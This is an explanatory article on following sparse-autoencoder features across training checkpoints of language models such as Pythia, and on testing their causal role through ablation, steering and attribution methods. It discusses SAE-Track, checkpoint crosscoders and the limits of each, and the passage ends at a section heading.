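# Following interpretable features across training checkpoints and testing their causal role

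## Sparse features, checkpoints and causal tests

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Most users only use the last checkpoint, but researchers can use the earlier ones to study when an ability or a fault appeared, and what else changed inside the network around that time.

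To answer such questions, researchers need units they can recognise inside the network. Since 2023, many have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the rule for when it fires, is a feature, and people can often tell what a feature responds to, such as apostrophes or legal citations. Researchers compare features across checkpoints to try to date when a feature appears and relate it to a behaviour such as hallucination, which means fluent output that is false or not supported by the given source. They then remove or strengthen the feature while the model runs to test whether it affects the behaviour.

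This work repeatedly uses cross-entropy, which training lowers. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 every time has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

### The residual stream and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that it forms a direct path from the input to the output. In Pythia-70M, a small open model widely used in research, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token. Inside a layer, attention heads move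 information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately using hidden units called neurons.

Studying such a network one neuron at a time often works poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations rarely interfere with each other as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

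Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition, because a neuron that responds to several inputs can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single input. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to 0.69 nats.

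Researchers again disagree about how much this affects modern models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in one Qwen model have a single main job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model on every pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same allowance for lost accuracy. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token, with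 the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the concepts in a neuron's inputs or in its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" for both. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. All of these findings concern MLP neurons. For the residual stream, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect individual coordinates to line up with concepts.

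### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and passes it through two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the common form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and the result z lists the feature activations. The decoder multiplies each activation zᵢ by that feature's decoder direction dᵢ (column i of D) and adds the products to get the reconstruction x̂. The offsets b and c are learned. The length of dᵢ is the decoder norm, which most SAEs fix at 1. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a dictionary entry as this pair of an activation rule and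 a direction.

Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features for 512 coordinates. With so many directions available, an SAE could reconstruct x in endless ways, most of them useless to a reader, so training has to favour the ones that use few features at a time. The older method adds a penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

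L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues drop it and train on reconstruction error alone. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The Pythia-70M dictionaries just mentioned use this encoder with k = 16. Large dictionaries also tend to accumulate dead features, which stop firing. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures, and 7% with them in a dictionary of 16 million features.

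The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore write x = x̂ + ε and include the error ε in their analysis. In their Pythia-70M dictionaries, the error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Even a small error can substantially worsen a model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A behaviour may thus depend on activity that no feature in the dictionary captures.

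To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts share. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a language model, which reads sample texts, writes a description of the feature, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, a feature for the number 5 scored 0.57, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero.

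High scores can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a good score because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but it also covers many in which the feature does not fire. In work on hallucination, a label such as "uncertainty" could easily be too broad in the same way.

### Checkpoints and the identity problem

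Outsiders can study training only if the developer publishes the checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the most used collection, *Pythia*, for this purpose. It has 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step to the end at step 143,000. All models in a series saw the same data in the same order, so a researcher can look up which text they saw between two checkpoints. Each thousand-step interval covers about 2.1 billion tokens, and the checkpoints alone can't show when within that interval a feature appeared. BLOOM, a multilingual family with models of up to 176 billion parameters, has at least eight checkpoints per model by Biderman and colleagues' count. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI also have intermediate checkpoints.

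Suppose now that a researcher trains one SAE on the checkpoint at step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint at step 20,000, and that feature 512 in the earlier dictionary fires on apostrophes. Feature 512 in the later dictionary may fire on anything. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explain why. If one shuffles the rows of the encoder and applies the same shuffle to the columns of the decoder, the SAE computes exactly the same function with different numbering. Nothing in the loss favours one order over another, so a feature's number carries no information outside its own dictionary. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, which trains separate SAEs on six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model, accordingly names every feature by checkpoint and number together. (*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) spaces those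 checkpoints by factors of ten, from step 10 to step 100,000, and adds the final one at step 988,240.)

Two dictionaries can differ in the order of their features and in the features themselves. Paulo and Belrose handle the difference in order with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some features may still have no good match, because even dictionaries trained on the same activations contain some different features when only the random seed changes. A feature without a partner at the later checkpoint may therefore have vanished from the model, or the later SAE may have failed to find it.

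Matching features across checkpoints also requires choosing a measure of similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish similarity of direction, of firing and of effect on the output. They prove that two features can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. They compare dictionaries for one fixed model. Between checkpoints, the model's later layers change too, so a feature could keep its direction and firing pattern while its effect on the output changes.

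A researcher could avoid matching features across checkpoints by training one SAE on the final checkpoint and running it on all the earlier ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies this method to Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the last residual stream into a score for every token. The final SAE described the finished model well but failed on early checkpoints. Separate SAEs reconstructed each checkpoint, but they used many more features at a time and shared no feature numbering. The remaining options link features across checkpoints during training, either by starting each dictionary from the previous one or by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary with shared feature activations and separate decoder directions for each checkpoint.

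### Ablation, steering and the indirect effect

Following a feature through training leaves open whether the model makes any use of it. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model runs and watch the output. The usual interventions all have the same form,

x′ = x + a·dᵢ

and differ only in the amount a. Ablation takes the feature out, by setting its activation to zero or to its average μᵢ over a dataset. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction, whether or not the feature was firing. Jørgensen and Hansen use a variant, clamping, which holds the activation at a chosen value v. They decode the edited activations and add the reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen feature changes.

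Take an activation x = (2, 1), a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a feature activation of 1.5.

| Intervention | Amount a | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −zᵢ = −1.5 | (1.1, −0.2) |
| Mean ablation, average 0.5 | μᵢ − zᵢ = −1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Clamping at 2 | v − zᵢ = 0.5 | (2.3, 1.4) |
| Steering by +2 | 2 | (3.2, 2.6) |

Zero ablation subtracts only what this feature contributed to x, so it does not erase the direction from the vector. The dot product of x with the direction falls from 2 to 0.5, because other features that point partly the same way remain, as does the error term.

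To express the result as a number, one picks an output measure m. For grammar this could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is"; for hallucination it could be the log probability of a false answer minus that of a true one. The indirect effect of a feature is the change that ablation causes in m:

IEᵢ = m(with zᵢ set to 0) − m(unchanged)

A negative value means the feature was raising m. Marks and colleagues also use a version with paired inputs, in which they set the feature to its value on a contrasting text ("The teachers" for "The teacher") instead of to zero.

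Each exact indirect effect costs a run of the model, which is too much for tens of thousands of features at dozens of checkpoints. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a gradient, the slope of m with respect to the feature's activation:

IEᵢ ≈ (∂m/∂zᵢ) · (0 − zᵢ)

One backward pass gives this estimate for all features at once. It assumes that the slope stays constant all the way down to zero, and often it does not. Integrated gradients instead average the slope over N points between zero and the actual activation:

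IEᵢ ≈ (0 − zᵢ) · (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂zᵢ, taken at 0, zᵢ/N, 2zᵢ/N, …, (N−1)zᵢ/N

Suppose m = zᵢ² and zᵢ = 1.5. The true effect of ablation is −2.25. The slope at 1.5 is 3, so the plain gradient estimate is −4.5, twice the true effect, while integrated gradients with ten points give about −2.03. In a real model, Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found the plain estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

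TopK dictionaries add a difficulty, because a small change in the scores can push one feature out of the top k and let another in. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers, and the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard gradient estimate holds this set fixed. On one Pythia-70M pair, its median error for the next layer's activations was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Redoing the top-k selection cut the error to 0.121. Oddly, the corrected activations were worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting the model's actual preference between verb forms. Gradient estimates are probably best used to shortlist features for confirmation by real ablations.

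Ablations need a random control, which applies the same intervention at the same strength to randomly chosen features or directions. Any change to the residual stream disturbs the model somewhat, and a large one can ruin its output whatever the direction. If removing a candidate feature lowers accuracy by ten points and removing a random one lowers it by nine, little of the drop is specific to the candidate. Steering results are particularly easy to misread without this control because the experimenter sets the strength.

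Ablating a feature sometimes has the effect its label would suggest. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, it weakened the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. This token follows the apostrophe in words such as "let's".

### Prediction, effect and origin

Papers in this area make three kinds of claim about a feature, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

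The weakest claim about a feature is that it predicts a behaviour. To test this for hallucination, researchers have the model answer many questions, mark which answers are hallucinations, and check whether the feature's activation separates them from the other answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the behaviour has a higher activation than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A feature that scores well is only a candidate cause. For example, a feature that detects chemical formulas might predict errors simply because chemistry questions are hard.

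Ablation and steering test a stronger claim, that the feature affects the output of a given checkpoint. A positive result is good evidence if the experiment includes a random control, but a negative result is harder to interpret because other parts of the model may do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a small two-layer transformer that solves a labelling task using induction heads, which are attention heads that find a matching earlier item and copy what followed it. Removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect, but the strongest head on its own reached 98% accuracy. Someone who only removed heads one at a time would have wrongly concluded that hardly any of them mattered.

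The result also holds only for the checkpoint tested. In the same network, first-layer heads contributed directly to the task early in training but no longer did by the end.

The strongest claim is that the feature's formation during training produced the behaviour. A feature that appears at the same checkpoint as a behaviour is consistent with this claim, but the two may share a cause, and ablating the feature at every checkpoint tests only saved copies of the model. Singh and colleagues call evidence from saved checkpoints correlational for this reason, and intervene on training itself by holding chosen activations fixed while the network learns. When they trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task, though somewhat later, whichever head they left on. The head that dominates the finished network was therefore not necessary for the network to learn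 the task.

Researchers can also change the training data. Biderman and colleagues retrained Pythia models over the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, which reduced measured gender bias on the benchmark they targeted. This links the bias to the training text, but not to any particular feature.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studies a behaviour that a model picked up from training texts warning against it. Holding four linked features at zero while the model generated text left the rate of the behaviour at 88%, but holding the identified features at zero during further fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. The paper explains that the learned association is spread over many features and pathways, which compensate for the missing ones until training changes the weights. That is plausible, but fine-tuning alone could have lowered the rate. Repeating the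 same fine-tuning with randomly chosen features held at zero would settle the question.

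## Starting each dictionary from the previous one: SAE-Track on Pythia-410M

A researcher can keep feature numbers comparable across checkpoints by training only the first dictionary from scratch and starting each later one from the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and Wang, December 2024, revised 2025) introduced a method called SAE-Track that does this. It was an early attempt to follow SAE features through pretraining, and later papers offer alternatives.

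SAE-Track first trains an ordinary SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint's activations. The SAE for each later checkpoint starts from the trained weights of the previous SAE and trains briefly on the new activations. Because of this warm starting, feature 512 at each later checkpoint begins as a copy of feature 512 at the previous one, and the numbering carries over through the whole series.

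In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained SAEs with the L1 penalty on the residual stream entering layer 4 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They trained one dictionary for every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and for every fifth checkpoint after that, 58 in total. The first used 300 million tokens of activations from the untrained model, the next four used 5 million tokens each, and the rest used 15 million each. Training all 58 took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 17.4 billion needed to train each one separately on 300 million.

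Fine-tuning an existing SAE also took far less data than training a new one in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. An SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 5 million activations from the chat version, reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well, and about as sparsely, as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Warm starting also lets researchers train each dictionary as soon as its checkpoint appears, while the language model is still training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one shared dictionary on many checkpoints, which means waiting until all of them exist.

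### The continuity theorem

Warm starting makes sense if activations change little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem about x(t), the activation for a fixed token in a fixed text after training step t. It has two assumptions:

- The gradient of the training loss never has a length greater than G.
- The activation is Lipschitz in the weights of the earlier layers, with constant L. In other words, moving those weights by a distance d moves the activation by at most L·d.

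If the learning rate η is smaller than ε/(LG), then

‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ < ε

In the proof, a step of gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, so by at most ηG. The activation then moves by at most LηG, which is less than ε by the condition on η.

The theorem bounds how far an activation can move in a single training step, but few of the dictionaries are a single step apart. Over n steps, the same argument gives a bound of nε. From step 1,000 onwards, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound is a thousand times looser. After step 23,000, where SAE-Track uses every fifth checkpoint, it is five thousand times looser. If one step can move an activation by at most 0.01, the bound over 5,000 steps is 50, which is enough to reverse the direction of any activation shorter than 25.

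Activations probably move much less than this in practice, because successive steps partly cancel and the learning rate falls late in training, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so ηG no longer limits the size of a step. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may depart from their assumptions, and they name widely spaced checkpoints as one reason nobody can follow every early feature to the end.

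The theorem also puts no limit on how far the dictionary can move during retraining, even if the activations barely change.

### Token-level and concept-level features

Xu and colleagues sort features by what makes them fire. A token-level feature fires mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature fires on various tokens with related meanings. For example, a feature for user authentication fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". They treat the two types as ends of a spectrum, with features for word endings such as "-ed" and "-ing" in between.

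Token-level features were present at every checkpoint, including the untrained model. Most other features in the untrained model were noise, and concept-level features formed during training. Following individual features through the series, Xu and colleagues distinguished three patterns, which they call maintaining, shifting and grouping. Their examples from Pythia-410M include these:

| Pattern | Feature | Step 0 | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | Step 143,000 |
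|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | 61632 | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting to another token | 40671 | "ignorance" | "Function" and the French "graisse" | "Function" |
| Shifting to a concept | 30867 | words starting with "Catal" | "Catalan", "Louis", "Louisiana" | Spanish names such as Luis and Fernando |
| Grouping | 36072 | unrelated words | a mixture that includes "compelling" | "compelling" and "credible" |

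A network with random weights has interpretable features because it still turns similar inputs into similar outputs. Two occurrences of "information" in similar contexts enter the network as nearly the same vectors and come out close together, so an SAE can pick out the cluster without any learning by the language model. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* mentions a related concern that single-token features from a random transformer may describe the dataset more than the model. The early presence of token-level features is therefore weak evidence about when Pythia-410M learned anything.

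A feature can also change while its obvious label stays the same. Feature 20242 could be labelled "firm" throughout training because it always fired on that word. In the untrained model, it fired on both senses of the word, as in "hold firm" and "landscape design firm", but by the end its top examples were all about companies.

The shifting features are the most awkward for the method. Feature 40671 keeps its number while moving from "ignorance" to "Function", two tokens with unrelated meanings. It is more likely that a slot in the dictionary lost one use and gained another than that a single feature changed over time, and the final dictionary may well represent "ignorance" under a different number. Warm starting gives every slot a continuous record, but a reader still has to check at each checkpoint whether the slot holds the same feature. Xu and colleagues do not claim to track features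 strictly, and describe SAE-Track as a tool for study. They did not ablate or steer any feature, so the study is purely descriptive.

### Measuring how a feature forms

To find out whether features form suddenly or gradually, Xu and colleagues define a formation progress measure. For each feature i, they use the final dictionary to find the 25 token positions in the dataset where the feature fires most strongly. They then run the same texts through an earlier checkpoint, from step t, and compare the activations at those positions with one another:

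Mᵢ(t) = S(the 25 positions, at step t) − S(random positions, at step t)

S is the average similarity, usually cosine, over all pairs in the set. A set of 25 positions has 300 pairs. If their average similarity is 0.8 and that of random positions is 0.5, the measure is 0.3. A second version replaces the raw activations with the feature activations that the SAE for step t computes from them.

The measure was high from the start and fairly stable for token-level features, while it rose gradually for concept-level features. Xu and colleagues got similar trends with Jaccard similarity, which is based only on which features two positions share. They also mapped the activations onto a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep nearby points together. The examples for concept-level features were scattered at step 0, gathered between steps 16 and 5,000, and formed clear clusters by step 50,000.

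These curves follow 25 positions chosen because they strongly activate one feature of the final SAE, so the positions belong together at the end by construction. A rising curve shows when the model began to represent these particular examples alike. It can't show what the feature with that number was doing earlier. For feature 40671, the measure would follow 25 occurrences of "Function" back to step 0 and probably give them a high score, although the feature fired on "ignorance" at step 0. Features that formed halfway through training and then disappeared have no curve.

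One advantage of the version based on raw activations is that warm starting between earlier checkpoints can't have produced its gradual rise. This version uses the model's own activations at every step and needs only the final dictionary to choose the examples. The version based on feature activations depends on the earlier dictionaries, so warm starting could have affected its results.

The measure has two other problems, both of which Xu and colleagues discuss:

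- **Repeated tokens** can raise the score without any learning. Suppose that 10 of a feature's 25 examples end in "-ing" and 15 in "-ed". Then 45 + 105 = 150 of the 300 pairs have the same ending, and these pairs may already be similar in an untrained network.
- **The random baseline** can move. In one GPT-2 model from Stanford, almost all activations briefly pointed the same way early in training. The similarity of random positions came close to 1, which pushed the measure to nearly zero for every feature. The dictionaries also tracked features less reliably around that point.

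The second problem was severe in only one of the tested models. The overall trends otherwise held in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, in small and medium GPT-2 models, and at four deeper layers of Pythia-410M.

### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its direction in the final dictionary. The cosine similarity was fairly flat at first, then rose sharply and levelled off towards the end. They describe a feature as formed once it has acquired the meaning it will keep, and many directions kept moving after that point. So a feature could fire on the same kind of text at two checkpoints while adding a noticeably different vector to the reconstruction.

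A steering direction from the final checkpoint may therefore work badly on an earlier one, even if the feature already fires on the right texts there.

However, some of the movement may come from the SAE, which trains again at every checkpoint. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, first on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoder directions of different runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Liu found the same gap in Pythia models, including Pythia-410M. A dictionary that reconstructs well can therefore still be far from its final directions. In SAE-Track, training on 15 million more tokens at each checkpoint would keep changing the dictionary even if the language model had stopped changing.

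One can measure this effect by retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, calls this a null step. The researchers warm-started SAEs across fine-tuning checkpoints of a small model, then repeated the procedure with the model frozen. In one comparison at layer 18, retraining alone accounted for about 95% of the drift, or 91% after correcting for inactive features. The share should be lower in pretraining, where the model changes far more, especially in the first few thousand steps. The model changes slowly late in pretraining, so a null step matters most for the small movements that Xu and colleagues saw in already formed features.

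### Whether warm starting creates the continuity

Starting each SAE from the previous one's weights can hide drift, while retraining from scratch can exaggerate it. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and matched the features in each pair by direction. The average cosine distance between matched features was 0.200 when the two SAEs had different random starts and 0.112 when both started from the same decoder directions. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts converge. Only stabilisation is good evidence that the activations determine the features. SAE-Track starts each dictionary from the previous one, so the similarity between consecutive dictionaries is evidence only of stability.

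An SAE may also stay near its starting point because moving further barely reduces the loss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to where they began. They forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The restricted SAEs explained only about 6% less of the variance than normal ones, and their features scored about as well on an automated interpretability test. A warm-started dictionary could similarly fit a new checkpoint well with directions that are partly left over from the old one.

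Xu and colleagues ran two relevant control experiments. In the first, they trained an SAE on the final checkpoint in the usual way and compared it with the last SAE in their series. The two had similar loss, explained variance and number of features active at once, and the warm-started SAE converged much faster. This addresses the concern that a long chain of short training runs produces a poor dictionary. But these three measures are averages over the whole dictionary, and two SAEs can match on all of them while containing different features.

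In the second control, Xu and colleagues started from the SAE for the final checkpoint and fine-tuned it backwards through the earlier ones. They were concerned that early features might leave too little of the dictionary's capacity for the complex features that form later. The formation curves and the alignment of decoder directions looked much the same in reverse, which is reasonable evidence against the idea that this caused the original results.

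The reverse series still uses warm starts, so it can't rule out that warm starting makes neighbouring dictionaries look alike. If each dictionary moves only a little from its neighbour, similarity to the final dictionary will rise towards the end of training, whichever direction the chain is built in. A stronger test would compare the forward and reverse dictionaries for the same checkpoint, such as step 5,000, feature by feature. If they contained the same features, the direction of the chain would matter little.

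Some independent evidence already supports the claim that what a feature fires on settles before its direction does. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found the same order in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained the dictionaries separately and matched them afterwards by when the features fire.

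## One dictionary shared by 32 checkpoints of Pythia

Warm starting links each dictionary only to its neighbours in the series. A crosscoder instead uses one dictionary for all the checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same number throughout. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to find features that span several layers of a model, and also used it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues applied it to pretraining, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

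A crosscoder treats a feature as the same one as long as it fires on the same texts, even if its direction changes. So a feature can't keep its number while changing from "ignorance" to "Function", as one did in SAE-Track.

### How a crosscoder works

Ge and colleagues run the same text through all 32 checkpoints and record the activation vector at the same layer and token position in each, x₁ to x₃₂. Every checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ and decoder matrix Dₜ. The scores from all the encoders add up to one shared list of feature activations z, and each decoder turns that list into a reconstruction for its own checkpoint:

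z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E₃₂x₃₂ + c)

x̂ₜ = Dₜz + bₜ

The function σ sets low scores to zero. Suppose there are only two checkpoints. On the word "teachers", a feature for plural nouns gets a score of 0 from the early encoder and 2 from the late one. Its activation is then 2 for both checkpoints. If its decoder vector has length 0 at the early checkpoint and 1.5 at the late one, the feature adds nothing to the early reconstruction and a vector of length 3 to the late one.

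Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all checkpoints plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ · ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖)

Here dᵢ,ₜ is the decoder direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and zᵢ · ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖ is the feature's contribution at that checkpoint, meaning the length of the vector it adds. If the penalty applied to zᵢ alone, training could lower it without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder norm. Most SAEs prevent this by fixing the norms at 1, but a crosscoder lets them vary because it is meant to measure how they differ between checkpoints.

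### Decoder norm as a sign of presence

The penalty shrinks a feature's decoder norm at checkpoints where the feature is absent. This is easiest to see in the version that Lindsey and colleagues used, where Ω simply returns its input. Suppose the feature fires on some text, and the activation at checkpoint t contains a component of length a along its direction that no other feature covers. A contribution of length c leaves a squared error of (a − c)² and costs λc. The total is smallest at

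c = a − λ/2, or c = 0 if a is below λ/2.

With λ = 1, a component of length 3 gets a contribution of 2.5, and a component of length 0 gets none. Since zᵢ is the same at both checkpoints, this difference must come from the decoder norm. Ge and colleagues therefore read the norm at each checkpoint as the strength of the feature there. This reading can miss a weak feature, because the formula also gives a contribution of zero to a component of length 0.4, which is present in the model.

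Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate penalty. Their Ω is tanh, which levels off at 1, so it shrinks large contributions very little, and an extra factor increases the penalty on features that fire often. They also count a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there exceeds a learned threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and a score of 0.5, a feature is active where its decoder norm is 1 and inactive where its norm is 0.1. As a side effect, absent features keep small positive norms instead of falling to exactly zero.

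A decoder norm describes what a feature writes to a checkpoint, but the feature's activation may come from other checkpoints. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a mismatch of this kind in crosscoders that span eight layers of one model. The decoder norms were spread almost evenly over the layers, but setting the input from one layer at a time to zero showed that the average feature's activation depended on only about two layers. In a checkpoint crosscoder, a feature's activation might similarly come mostly from a few late checkpoints. A large norm at step 4,000 would then mean only that the model at that step has some direction that correlates with what the feature detects in later checkpoints.

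Ge and colleagues ran a test that partly addresses this. For each feature and checkpoint in a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 features, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature fires. The probes made smaller errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.867 across features. Since each probe reads a single checkpoint, the shared encoder can't have supplied information missing from that checkpoint. The norm therefore seems to be a good guide to how clearly a checkpoint represents whatever the feature responds to. The largest dictionaries, which supplied most of the results, could behave differently.

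### Before and after step 1,000

The main crosscoders have 98,304 features for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and 32,768 for layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, both middle layers. Ge and colleagues trained each on 800 million tokens, using all 20 public checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, the last at step 143,000. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone, with similar sparsity.

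Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features are present in the untrained model, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly decay. Emergent features start to form around step 1,000 and peak at different times, some abruptly and others gradually. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features date from initialisation. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that single-token features exist before any training.

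The loss falls steeply well before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something before most features appear. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the real frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens. The predictions came close to both early on, and the loss approached the lowest value a model can reach from these frequencies alone. They conclude that training has a statistical phase, in which the model learns which tokens and pairs are common, followed by a feature-learning phase.

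The decoder directions also turned sharply around step 1,000. Directions from before and after this point were nearly perpendicular on average, while later directions rotated slowly and stayed noticeably similar to those just after the turn. However, this average covers emergent features, which by definition had very small decoder norms before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector can be mostly noise, so the turn may partly reflect that these features had not yet formed.

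The features mostly lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the share of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and most emergent features had lifetimes above 60%. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before that step, so even if the feature lasts to the end, its lifetime is only 21/32, or 66%. But lifetime counts checkpoints rather than training time, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints fall in the first 7% of training, before step 10,000.

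The evidence that complex features form later is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated with the training step at which each feature peaked (r = 0.309, p = 0.002). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in when features peak (r² ≈ 0.095).

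A comparison of specific feature types in Pythia-6.9B gives clearer support. Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to identify 230 previous-token features, which respond to the previous token; 827 induction features, which fire when a token from an earlier sequence comes up again; and 822 features that fire throughout a particular kind of context. The previous-token features emerged around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and the other two types mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense for induction, because a model must represent which token followed the earlier occurrence before it can copy that token.

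### Features for subject-verb agreement

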